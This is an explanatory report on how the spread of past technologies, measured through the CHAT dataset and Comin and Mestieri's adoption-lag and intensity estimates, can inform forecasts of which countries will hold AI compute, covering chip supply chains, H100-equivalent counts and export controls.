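# What the spread of past technologies between countries predicts about who will hold AI compute

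## What AI compute is and why its spread between countries is in question

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. Developers need it at two stages. In training, chips adjust the billions of numbers inside a model while it processes text, images and other data, and a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less arithmetic for each answer, but the demand lasts as long as people use the model. Some definitions are wider. *The geography of AI compute*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also includes the software that works with the chips. But the chips are the part that has a physical location and that analysts can count.

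Most of this capacity is in very few countries. *AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Many earlier technologies also started in a handful of places. Steam power, electricity and the telephone then spread over decades, and enough records survive for economists to measure how fast each one reached other countries and how heavily those countries came to use it. If AI compute is following a similar path, the same records can help to forecast who will hold it. There are reasons to think that it may not be, several of which concern how the chips are made.

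### Chips, data centres and a unit to count them in

An AI chip is a processor built to do a vast number of multiplications and additions at once, which is nearly all the arithmetic AI models need. A laptop's main processor handles more kinds of instruction, but only a few at a time. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known AI chips, called GPUs because they descend from graphics processing units. Google designs the TPU, Amazon designs Trainium, and China's Huawei designs Ascend. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven, and costs as much as a car. Nvidia's H100, for example, had a release price of $34,000 in 2022.

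A bare count of chips misleads, because newer chips do far more work. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, so a new chip may do ten times as much arithmetic as one from five years earlier. Analysts get round this by converting every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the following calculation:

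H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of the H100)

An 8-bit operation multiplies or adds short, fairly imprecise numbers. Developers now use this number format widely for both training and inference. The H100 can perform about two thousand trillion of these operations a second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

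H100e is based on chips' specifications, and chips in real use can fall short of them, for example while they wait for data from memory or from one another. The unit also misses some kinds of progress. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100e therefore understates what the newest chips can do for agentic inference, and comparisons between countries are less accurate the more their chips differ in age or make. The counts are also estimates, because chip companies publish few exact sales figures. For most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the lower end.

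The chips run in data centres. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometres of each other, that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. From the air, a data centre looks much like a group of warehouses. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database, analysts recognise one by the cooling equipment on or around the buildings, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation.

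The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI and rocket company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the site had 1.1 million H100e in about 440,000 Nvidia chips, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s. Epoch AI now puts it at 1.475 million H100e, with 1,246 megawatts of power for computing equipment, enough for a city like San Diego. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses to estimate costs, a site of this size would cost about $47 billion, more than many countries produce in a year.

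Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which some 16 million were already running. The number of chips sold was also about 20 million, but only by coincidence, since many chips are weaker than an H100 and many are stronger. Epoch AI also estimates that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. As a rough extrapolation, if the total grew at the same pace, it reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, and Colossus 2 alone would make up three to four percent of it.

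### The few firms that make the chips

An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre, and very few companies can do the work at most of the steps. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei each design their own chips. This first step takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The designer then sends the design as a set of files to a chip factory, or fab.

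Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. It forms the circuits on wafers, discs of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across, each yielding dozens of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for chips of this class. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC depends on ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on the silicon.

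The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit next to it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one package, using a process that virtually all high-end AI chips rely on. The chips are then assembled into servers, such as a current Nvidia model that holds 72 of them. This last step is less concentrated. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of it, and American companies such as Dell and Supermicro sell complete systems.

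Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps allows. In Epoch AI's judgement, memory was perhaps the slowest in late 2025. Packaging had also been a bottleneck, and TSMC expanded its capacity from at most 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to at least 65,000 two years later, according to analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI. Even so, the leaders of most major AI companies have said that they want more chips than they can get. Huawei is partly outside this chain. American export controls, laws that ban the sale of listed goods to foreign buyers or require a licence for it, restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. It accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

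By the later nineteenth century, engineering works in many countries were building their own steam engines. A country without an AI chip industry today has little prospect of making its own chips within a decade, so it has to buy them. Its income limits what it can pay, but when chips are short, its access also depends on its place in the queue and on the consent of any government with jurisdiction over part of the supply chain.

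### General-purpose technologies and how they reach a country

Economists class a few technologies, including steam power and electricity, as general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*, a 1995 article by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, gave the standard definition, which has three criteria. The technology is pervasive, meaning that a large part of the economy uses it. It has room to improve for a long time after its invention. It also has "innovational complementarities", meaning that each improvement makes it more worthwhile for the industries that use the technology to invent things of their own, and these inventions raise demand for further improvement. For example, once manufacturers could fit a small electric motor to each machine, they redesigned machines and whole factories around it, and the new factories bought more power.

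AI is a strong candidate for a general-purpose technology. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) treats it as one and compares its spread with that of steam, electricity and the internet. AI chips do well on the criterion of improvement, since the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. The third criterion, whether a technology leads to further inventions, is harder to judge so early because those inventions can take decades to appear.

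AI is the general-purpose technology, and AI compute is the equipment that delivers it, much as power stations deliver electricity. Compute can still be compared with older technologies, because much of the evidence on them is also a count of equipment, such as telephones. Distance may matter more to the comparison, since a data centre in Iowa can answer a question from Nairobi within seconds, whereas a power station serves customers on its own grid.

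Economists measure two things when a technology spreads from one country to another. The adoption lag is the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. The intensity of use is how heavily the country uses the technology once it has arrived, compared with other countries. For example, suppose a rich country and a poor country both opened their first telephone exchange in 1886, ten years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone. Fifty years later, the rich country had one telephone for every ten people, while the poor country had one for every thousand, in ministries, banks and a few wealthy households. Both countries had an adoption lag of ten years, but the rich country's intensity of use was a hundred times as high.

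New technologies have been reaching poorer countries faster. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That does not show that AI chips will spread as quickly, because people can use ChatGPT heavily in a country that has no AI chips. Use per person was also lower in middle-income countries than in rich ones, since middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people but produced only half of the traffic.

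The distinction between arrival and intensity already affects the statistics on compute. In a 2023 pilot study, the OECD located the "cloud regions" of six large cloud companies, the places from which they rent out computing over the internet. It found 187 regions in 39 economies. Only 13 OECD countries hosted public cloud compute fit for training advanced AI systems. Four more had chips suitable only for running them, and the other members had none. The method measures arrival because it records which types of chip are available in a place but not how many, so a country with a thousand chips can score as well as one with a million.

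### The question

If AI compute spreads as earlier technologies did, it will reach most countries after a delay, and richer countries will hold more of it. But the delay could be very short, because a cloud company can fill a building with imported chips in a year or two, or very long, because one site can serve users on several continents and most countries may never need their own. Holdings could also depend on cheap electricity, the decisions of a few American companies and the terms of export licences rather than on income. Chips age quickly, though. Among leading designs, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) trained on it was 3.9 years, Epoch AI found. A country therefore has to keep spending to maintain its share of the world's compute, which is a reason to expect income to matter.

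Who will hold AI compute matters for AI rules because a government can most easily inspect or restrict chips within its own jurisdiction. Compute governance (the use of control over AI compute, or information about it, to set and enforce rules) therefore depends heavily on where the compute is. Predicting who will hold compute also provides a benchmark for a sovereign AI programme (a government's effort to secure compute or models under its own control), by estimating how much compute the country would probably have had without the programme. Such predictions help to show which states have leverage, the power to change another state's conduct by granting or withholding something it needs. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to use such leverage by restricting China's access to advanced AI chips.

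To predict who will hold AI compute, a forecaster first measures how past technologies spread and chooses the ones similar enough to AI compute to serve as comparisons. They then count the compute each country has now, predict each country's compute from income alone, check the predictions against the count, and look for what explains the countries that do not fit. With those results, they can project the distribution to 2030 and apply the projection to compute governance, sovereign AI programmes and leverage between states.

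## Measuring how past technologies spread between countries

Forecasting from past technologies requires comparable figures for many technologies and countries over a long period. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled such figures in a dataset called CHAT (Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology). Comin and Martí Mestieri then used it to estimate how late each technology reached each country and how heavily the country went on to use it. They found that new technologies reach poor countries much sooner than they did two centuries ago, but the gap in how heavily rich and poor countries use them has widened.

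### The CHAT dataset

CHAT has yearly figures on 104 technologies in 161 countries (Comin and Hobijn 2009, *The CHAT Dataset*). The series for the oldest technologies, such as steamships, begin in the early nineteenth century, and the dataset stops in 2003. Each series counts equipment, such as cars; output, such as tons of steel from a particular kind of furnace; or users, such as households with cable television. Dividing the count by population or GDP makes large and small countries comparable. H100e per head would be a measure of the same type.

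Earlier researchers had mostly measured the share of farmers or firms that had adopted a technology. That requires surveys of individual firms, which few countries have, and it treats a company with one computer the same as a company with a computer on every desk. CHAT's totals reflect both the number of users and how much each of them uses. The OECD's count of cloud regions has a similar weakness to the adoption shares, because it counts a small region the same as a large one.

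Coverage is very uneven. Health care accounts for 44 of the 104 technologies, and nearly all of those figures come from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. For many poor countries, a series begins long after the technology arrived. Border changes also complicate the data. Comin and Hobijn treat Russia and the Soviet Union as one country because most of the territory stayed together, but they treat Yugoslavia and its successor states as different countries. Some definitions changed over time as well. For example, Danish shipping statistics left out ferries and fishing boats until 1831, so Comin and Hobijn rescaled the earlier figures to match the later ones.

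The series also continue after a technology goes out of date. A fall in telegrams usually means that people had telephones, so an analyst studying how technologies spread has to cut such a series off before the decline. CHAT has no data on cloud computing or data centres. Its closest series count personal computers and internet users. DataHub, a website that hosts public datasets, offers all of CHAT as one file with a column for each technology, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

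### Late arrival and light use

One simple way to compare two countries' use of a technology is to count the years since the leader was last at the follower's present level. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a "usage lag" of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. *Technology Diffusion*, a handbook chapter by Comin and Mestieri (2014), describes a study of ten technologies by Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito. Countries' usage lags were often about as long as their lags in income per head, and the two were highly correlated.

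This is good evidence that income is correlated with holdings, and it doesn't depend on an economic model. But Uruguay's 41 years could mean that electricity arrived late, or that it arrived early and people could not afford much of it. The difference matters for a forecast because a gap that exists only because a technology arrived late should shrink over time, while a gap caused by light use may last.

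The traditional tool for studying diffusion, the S-curve, does not separate the two well. It describes the share of people or firms that have a technology, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling:

share at time *t* = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × *t*))

Here *b* sets the speed and *a* the position in time. S-curves fit shares well. They fit totals like those in CHAT much worse, because people can keep buying more cars or electricity after everybody has some, so the ceiling rises. In their chapter, Comin and Mestieri tried to fit S-curves to 3,921 pairs of a technology and a country, leaving out technologies in decline and series with too little curvature. The fit failed in 53% of cases. In Tanzania, for instance, cars per person declined because the population grew faster than the number of cars.

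### From a curve to a lag and an intensity

Comin and Hobijn found a better approach by plotting the totals on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. On such a plot of telephone lines divided by GDP, each country's curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The curves have nearly the same shape but are shifted relative to one another.

A sideways shift measures the adoption lag, because a country whose curve lies 30 years to the right reaches each point 30 years later. A vertical shift measures intensity of use, because a lower curve stays lower even after it has flattened. The working paper *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) finds that Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships lies 131 years to the right of Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers lies only 11 years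 to the right of the American one. The vertical gap is larger for computers, at 1.6 on the paper's logarithmic scale against 0.9 for ships.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, turned the sideways shift into estimates of adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in an article with the same title as the 2013 working paper, then estimated both shifts for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They used the following equation, which appears in Comin and Mestieri's 2017 manuscript of the article:

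ln(use) = *V* + ln(GDP) + *a* × *t* + *b* × [0.3 × ln(*t* − invention year − lag) − 0.7 × ln(GDP per head)] + time effect + error

*V* is the vertical shift for one technology in one country. *a* × *t* is a steady trend that allows for improvement in the technology over time. *b* sets how strongly the curve bends. GDP per head has a minus sign because higher incomes mean higher wages, which make whatever people produce with the technology more expensive. The time effect absorbs other changes that affect all technologies in a group of countries.

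The lag can be estimated because it is inside the logarithm, which rises fast when its argument is small and slowly when it is large. With *b* at about 4.6, the average in the manuscript, this term alone multiplies use by 2.6 between the first and second years after arrival, but adds under 3% between the fiftieth and fifty-first. So if a country's curve is still climbing steeply after allowing for its income, the technology must have arrived recently.

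The estimated lag is therefore an inference from the later shape of the curve, and the arrival date it implies may not be when the first machine reached the country. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in the draft of their 2010 article, illustrate this with steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to an American patent of 1788. They estimate that the ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan's estimated date is later than Argentina's because its curve is steeper, but its curve is also higher because Japan used more ships once it had them. The equation explains at least 85% of the variation in the data for the United States, Argentina and Nigeria, but only 14% for Japan, mostly because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of Japan's merchant fleet.

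Comin and Mestieri estimate the equation in two stages. They first estimate *a* and *b* for each technology from the American, British and French records, which are the longest and most reliable. Where one of these lacks the early years, they use German records instead. They then hold *a* and *b* fixed and estimate the lag and the vertical shift for every country. They convert the vertical shifts into intensities by dividing by *b*, adjusting for late arrival and comparing each country with the average of 17 "Western" countries. The list is from the economic historian Angus Maddison and includes Japan.

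The method rests on several assumptions:

- The curve for a given technology bends in the same way in every country.
- Each country has one lag per technology, which does not change as newer versions of the technology appear.
- Use rises in proportion to GDP if wages and everything else stay the same.
- GDP affects the use of any one technology, but that technology has little effect on GDP.

The last of these is reasonable for a single technology such as the telegraph. It would be harder to defend for all 25 at once, and Comin and Mestieri later argue that technologies together explain much of the difference in countries' incomes.

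### What the estimates show

The average adoption lag across all 25 technologies is 42 years. By technology, the average ranges from 130 years for spindles, the machines that spin cotton, to 6 years for the internet. The average intensity is 47% of the Western level. The table shows a selection of the technologies, with intensities converted from the logarithms in the manuscript.

| Technology | Invention year | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (West = 100%) |
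|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Combine harvesters | 1912 | 36 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The measured lags for the newest technologies are probably too short because the data stop in 2003. For example, the average for the internet excludes the 22-year lag of a country that first went online in 2005.

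Comin and Mestieri then test whether lags and intensities depend on when a technology was invented. For each year later a technology was invented, the lag is about 0.8% shorter in Western countries and about 1.1% shorter elsewhere. For a technology invented in 1820, the fitted lag is about 37 years in the West and 79 years elsewhere, a gap of 42 years. For one invented in 1983, the fitted lags are 11 and 14 years.

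By contrast, intensity outside the West, relative to the Western level, is 0.5% lower for each year later that a technology was invented, falling from 55% for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983. This trend is a weak guide to any single technology, because the invention year explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West, compared with 41% of the variation in lags. In the table, for example, cars and harvesters have much lower intensities than computers, which were invented later.

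Comin and Mestieri could not explain why the gap in intensity widened. Newer technologies did not need more capital than older ones, and they were no more likely to be general-purpose technologies. Geography did not change, and countries' institutions became more similar in quality over the period. Because the cause is unknown, it is hard to say whether the gap will keep widening.

In Comin and Hobijn's earlier estimates, differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for only 18%. A further 11% came from the overlap between the two, since the data cover different technologies in different countries, and 17% remained unexplained. So choosing the wrong comparison technology will probably cause a larger error in forecast arrival dates than misjudging a country.

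Countries' relative adoption speeds can also change. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted later ones about as quickly as the OECD countries. Their incomes rose very fast in the same decades, which fits the idea that income and adoption move together but does not show which came first.

### Technology and the income gap

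In 1820, average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri put the estimated lags and intensities into a model of economic growth to see how much of this widening they could reproduce. In the simulation, the ratio between the two groups' incomes grows by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 in the historical data. Their headline figure of 75% is 2.95 divided by 3.9.

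Long lags delayed the gains from the Industrial Revolution in poorer countries and account for about half of the income divergence during the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags alone would have narrowed the income gap. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the relative incomes of the two groups would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820. For recent technologies, then, how much of a technology a country holds matters more than whether the technology has arrived.

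The simulation does not prove that technology caused the divergence, because Comin and Mestieri take the lags and intensities as given. Weak schools or bad government could have both kept a country poor and limited its use of technology.

### Why the 47% is not a count of machines

The 47% compares the average country's intensity with the West's. It does not mean that the average country had 47 machines for every 100 in the West, relative to GDP. Intensity works like productivity in the model, and it is higher when more producers use the technology and lower when taxes or other barriers make the equipment more expensive. Higher intensity makes the technology's output cheaper, and customers then buy a lot more of it.

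The size of the response depends on a number, θ, that describes how easily customers switch between technologies:

percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in intensity = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

Comin and Mestieri's average estimate of θ is 1.28, so a 1% rise in intensity raises output by 4.6%. When the data are counts of equipment, the increase is 1 ÷ (θ − 1), or 3.6%. The effect compounds over a large gap. All else equal, a country with 47% of the Western intensity would produce about 3% as much with the technology per unit of GDP, and have about 7% as many machines.

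But everything else is not equal, because wages are lower in poor countries. Lower wages make the technology's output cheaper there, and the equation includes that effect separately. So the true ratio of machines is neither 47% nor 7%, and the intensity figure alone is not enough to work it out.

The manuscript's introduction gives 47% as the average for non-Western countries, but the figure comes from a table that includes Western countries, whose average is 100% by construction. Without them, the average is about 36%.

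### Income elasticities

Predicting holdings per head requires an income elasticity, the percentage by which holdings per head rise when income per head is 1% higher. If one country's income per head is ten times another's, its holdings per head are 10 times as large with an elasticity of 1, about 32 times with an elasticity of 1.5, and 100 times with an elasticity of 2. Small errors in the elasticity therefore lead to large errors in the forecast for very rich and very poor countries.

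Comin and Mestieri's main estimates assume an income elasticity of demand of 1. As a check, they also estimate the elasticity from the data, with one value for each of four groups of technologies, sorted by when they were invented. The estimates range from 1.58 for technologies invented before 1850 to 1.99 for those invented between 1850 and 1900, a group that includes electricity, telephones and cars. The estimate for technologies invented after 1950, including computers and the internet, lies between the two. The estimates show no clear trend over time, but all are above 1, meaning that demand rose faster than income.

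These elasticities come from changes over time within the United States, Britain and France, not from comparisons between rich and poor countries. They also measure the effect of income with wages held constant, while actual holdings reflect the effects of both. A forecaster would therefore be mistaken to apply 1.99 directly to a comparison between, say, Norway and Kenya.

A forecaster can estimate the elasticity of holdings more directly with CHAT. For a chosen year, the forecaster divides each country's telephones by its population, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the result against the logarithm of income per head. The slope is the elasticity. It includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany income, such as better roads, schools and power grids, which is useful when a country's income is all the forecaster knows about it. The same method works for electricity,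 cars and personal computers. Internet servers would be closer to AI compute, but CHAT has no series on them, so their elasticity has to come from other data.

Such a line can mislead in two ways. Its slope depends on the year, because a country that has recently received a technology is on the steep part of its adoption curve and may soon partly catch up. The line also leaves out countries with none of the technology, because zero has no logarithm. This omission matters for AI compute because so many countries have hardly any.

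### The World Bank's lag figures

The World Bank report gives lags of 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet. It cites Comin and Mestieri's 2018 article and a 2020 work by Gill for these figures, so they are not an independent check on the article's estimates.

In the full text of its report, the World Bank counts the years between a technology's first use in high-income countries and its wide adoption in lower-income ones. Comin and Mestieri count from invention to the arrival date implied by the adoption curve. The World Bank therefore gives 20 years for computers and the internet, while Comin and Mestieri's averages are 14 years for computers and 6 for the internet. Lags shrink in both sets of figures, but a forecaster should not combine the 20 and the 6 in one calculation.

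The World Bank's figures on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, show the same split in AI between a technology's arrival and how intensively people use it. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online, the gap per head of population is even larger.

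### Objections and checks

Dividing the world into "Western" and "non-Western" countries is crude, since the second group contains both Singapore and Ethiopia. As a check, Comin and Mestieri split the non-Western countries into four income groups, each with its own time effects. The estimates hardly changed, and adding a separate group for the fast-growing East Asian economies also made little difference.

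A deeper problem is that the country groups reflect hindsight. Maddison's Western countries are broadly the ones that ended up rich, and the four income groups rank countries by their income in 2000. Argentina and Chile were among the world's richest countries in the late nineteenth century, as Comin and Hobijn point out, yet both count as non-Western. Grouping countries by how they turned out makes the results more likely to show divergence. A further simulation partly addresses this by sorting countries into fifths by their income in 1820, 1913 and 2000 separately. For 2000, the richest fifth is 30.7 times as rich as the poorest in the simulation, compared with 27.5 times in the data. For 1820, the simulation fits less well and makes several of the richer groups too poor.

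Comin and Mestieri started with 1,841 pairs of a technology and a country and kept 1,189, or 65%. They dropped a pair if the estimated arrival came too far before the invention, or if the estimated lag between the two was too imprecise to distinguish reliably from zero. Most of the implausible cases had no data from the early years, when the curve bends, and the method cannot date the arrival without that bend.

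Comin and Hobijn dropped about the same proportion of cases and found other causes as well. In some African countries, decolonisation or civil war had disrupted adoption so badly that the curve bent the wrong way. The missing cases are therefore not a random sample. Comin and Hobijn suspect that dropping old technologies in poor countries, which tended to arrive latest, makes those countries' average lags look too short. If they are right, the gap in lags was wider in the past than the estimates suggest, and it has narrowed by more.

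Comin and Mestieri also tested whether the two trends held under several changes to the method. The table gives the change in lag or intensity for each year later that a technology was invented.

| Version of the estimate | Lag, West | Lag, elsewhere | Intensity, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.76% | −1.06% | −0.50% |
| Curves may bend differently in each country | −0.59% | −1.01% | −0.65% |
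| Five groups of countries instead of two | −0.84% | −1.09% | −0.54% |
| Income elasticity estimated, not fixed at 1 | −0.69% | −1.04% | −0.44% |
| Years after a technology became obsolete removed | −0.69% | −1.11% | −0.41% |
| No adjustment of intensity for late arrival | n/a | n/a | −0.37% |

In every version, lags shrink faster outside the West and relative intensity falls. The assumption of a common curve holds up fairly well, since the data do not reject it in 94% of cases. The share of the income gap that the simulation reproduces is a little more sensitive, falling from 75% to 67% when the income elasticity is free to vary.

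The figures also changed between drafts. The 2013 working paper covered 132 countries and attributed 80% of the income gap to technology. The 2014 chapter gave an average lag of 44 years and an average intensity of 54%. Its intensity for the internet was 38%, compared with 47% in the later manuscript. Differences of a few years or ten percentage points between technologies are therefore too small to base a forecast on.

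Mobile phones are the best-known exception to the pattern of widening gaps. Many people in poor countries got a mobile phone without having had a landline, and mobile phones overtook landlines there within a few years. The estimates stop in 2003 but already show part of this. Mobile phones had an average lag of 14 years and an average intensity of 48% of the Western level, compared with 49 years and 34% for landlines. A mobile network needs no wire to each home, so a country could skip the most expensive part of the older system.

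Removing the years after a technology became obsolete does not settle the objection that a new technology can be so much cheaper to install that poor countries close much of the gap. That check deals with old technologies in decline, such as the telegraph. The gap has not closed everywhere, and the World Bank reports that mobile phone ownership is still limited in low-income countries. But the trend of −0.5% a year is an average over 25 technologies, and a new technology can differ greatly from it if users need much less local equipment.

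## Choosing the past technologies to compare with AI compute

Telephones have reached every country, but nuclear power stations operate in about 30, more than seventy years after the first one began supplying a grid. A forecast for AI compute will therefore depend heavily on which of the two it is modelled on, and a forecaster needs reasons for choosing between them. Five properties of a technology strongly affect how widely it spreads: whether the equipment must be near its users, what the smallest useful unit costs, how many suppliers there are, how fast the equipment becomes obsolete, and whether states restrict its sale.

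### Five tests

Location matters because it determines whether a country needs equipment of its own. A household in Peru cannot use a telephone line in Canada, but a builder in Peru can use Canadian steel. AI compute is more like steel in this respect. The World Bank's *Compute* (2025), a report chapter on the equipment behind AI, ranks compute as the most heavily traded of four things countries need for AI, ahead of internet connections, data and skills. But live speech recognition and robot control work badly when the chips are far away, and some governments require sensitive data to stay in the country. Trade statistics also suggest that cloud companies serve many foreign customers from local sites. American exports of cloud computing and data storage came to $8.3 billion in 2023, equal to only 4% of the revenue of the three largest cloud providers. One likely reason is that a sale from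 a data centre in Frankfurt to a German firm does not count as an American export.

The cost of the smallest useful unit of AI compute depends on whether the buyer wants to run a model or train one. One chip costs about as much as a car, so a university or a bank can afford a server that runs a capable model. Training a leading model is far more expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI systems and finds that the hardware cost of the leading ones had doubled every year since 2019. The largest in March 2025, the first Colossus, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion. Most companies and many governments therefore can no longer afford to train models at the frontier.

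A technology spreads more easily when it has many suppliers, because a buyer turned away by one can go to another. The World Bank puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 70 to 95%. Its share of all AI chips shipped is much lower, at about half, probably because Google and Amazon keep most of the chips they design. Buyers who want chips in their own buildings therefore have less choice than Nvidia's share of shipments suggests.

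Obsolescence makes a share of the world's stock expensive to keep, but it also erodes the lead of whoever bought first. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, Nvidia's V100 chip supplied more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021. Its successor, the A100, was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 supplied more than half of the total by July 2024. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a system that equals the leader today and never expands would have 1 ÷ 2.5⁵, or about 1%, of the leader's performance after five years. A late but rich buyer could build up a large share in that time.

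The last test is whether governments restrict sales. American rules on AI chips since 2022 have precedents in the controls on nuclear technology and in earlier American limits on exports of powerful computers. No comparable system has covered electrical generators or telephones in peacetime.

The table applies the tests to seven past technologies in three groups: networks that people use locally, heavy industrial plants whose output is traded, and costly equipment that states restrict.

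| Technology | Must it stand near users? | Smallest useful unit | Suppliers | Useful life | Restricted sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes, on the same grid | Small generator, thousands of dollars or less | Many | Decades | No |
| Telephones | Yes | Small exchange, thousands of dollars | Many | Decades | Rarely |
| Internet access | Yes | Handset, tens of dollars | Many | Years | Rarely |
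| Steel | No | Small mill, tens of millions or more | Many | Decades | No |
| Aluminium smelting | No | Smelter, often over a billion | Several | Decades | No |
| Nuclear power | Yes, on the same grid | Reactor, billions | Few | 40 years or more | Yes |
| Supercomputers | No | Machine, millions | Few | About five years | Yes, for the fastest |
| AI compute | Mostly no | Server, hundreds of thousands; frontier training, billions | Few | About four years at the frontier | Yes, for the most advanced |

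Supercomputers are the closest match to AI compute, as expected given that many now contain the same chips. Nuclear power matches AI compute on suppliers, restrictions and cost at the frontier, but a power station lasts ten times as long and has to be on its customers' grid. Aluminium matches it on location. Electricity, the most common comparison, matches it on none of the five features.

### How far each technology spread

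The number of countries that hold a technology is a poor measure for networks, because nearly all countries hold them. Comin and Mestieri note that recording only whether a country has a technology is mainly useful for the period up to about 1900. The next table therefore also gives the share of the leading country or countries. All figures except those for supercomputers are approximate.

| Technology | Countries that hold it | Concentration over time |
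|---|---|---|
| Electricity | All | Largest producer: United States 40% in 1950, China a third now |
| Telephones (fixed lines) | All | United States: 65% in 1914, 25% in 1990 |
| Internet access | All | United States: over half of users in the mid-1990s, 5% now |
| Steel | At least 70 | Largest producer: United States 45% in 1950, China over half now |
| Aluminium smelting | 40 | Largest producer: United States 40% in 1960 and 15% in 2000, China 60% now |
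| Nuclear power | 25 in 1990, 30 now | Three largest producers: a little over half in both years |
| Supercomputers | 56 | Top 5% of countries: 58% of capacity in 1993, 65% in 2023 |

The networks began in a few countries and took decades to become much less concentrated. Russia adopted electricity late, despite being a great power. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) calculate from CHAT data that Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

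The internet is the most instructive of the three because only part of it must be near its users. Phones and connections have to be where the users are, and they have spread everywhere. The servers that answer requests can be elsewhere, and they have spread much less. The World Bank reports that in 2024 the United States hosted 50% of the world's secure internet servers and other high-income countries hosted 41%. Per person, the United States had 200 times as many as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. Someone who asks a chatbot a question also uses a phone and a connection at home, but the chip that answers may be on another continent, so AI use resembles internet access and AI compute resembles the servers.

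Dozens of countries make steel and aluminium, but production became less concentrated and then more so. The American share of both fell after the Second World War as other countries built plants, and then China built so many that it now makes more than half of the world's steel and aluminium. Because both metals are easy to ship, a country whose government is willing to finance plants can supply customers far beyond its borders. The minimum size of a steel plant also fell. A blast furnace with its supporting works costs billions, but an electric arc furnace, which melts scrap, can be profitable at a much smaller scale, and this has let many smaller countries enter.

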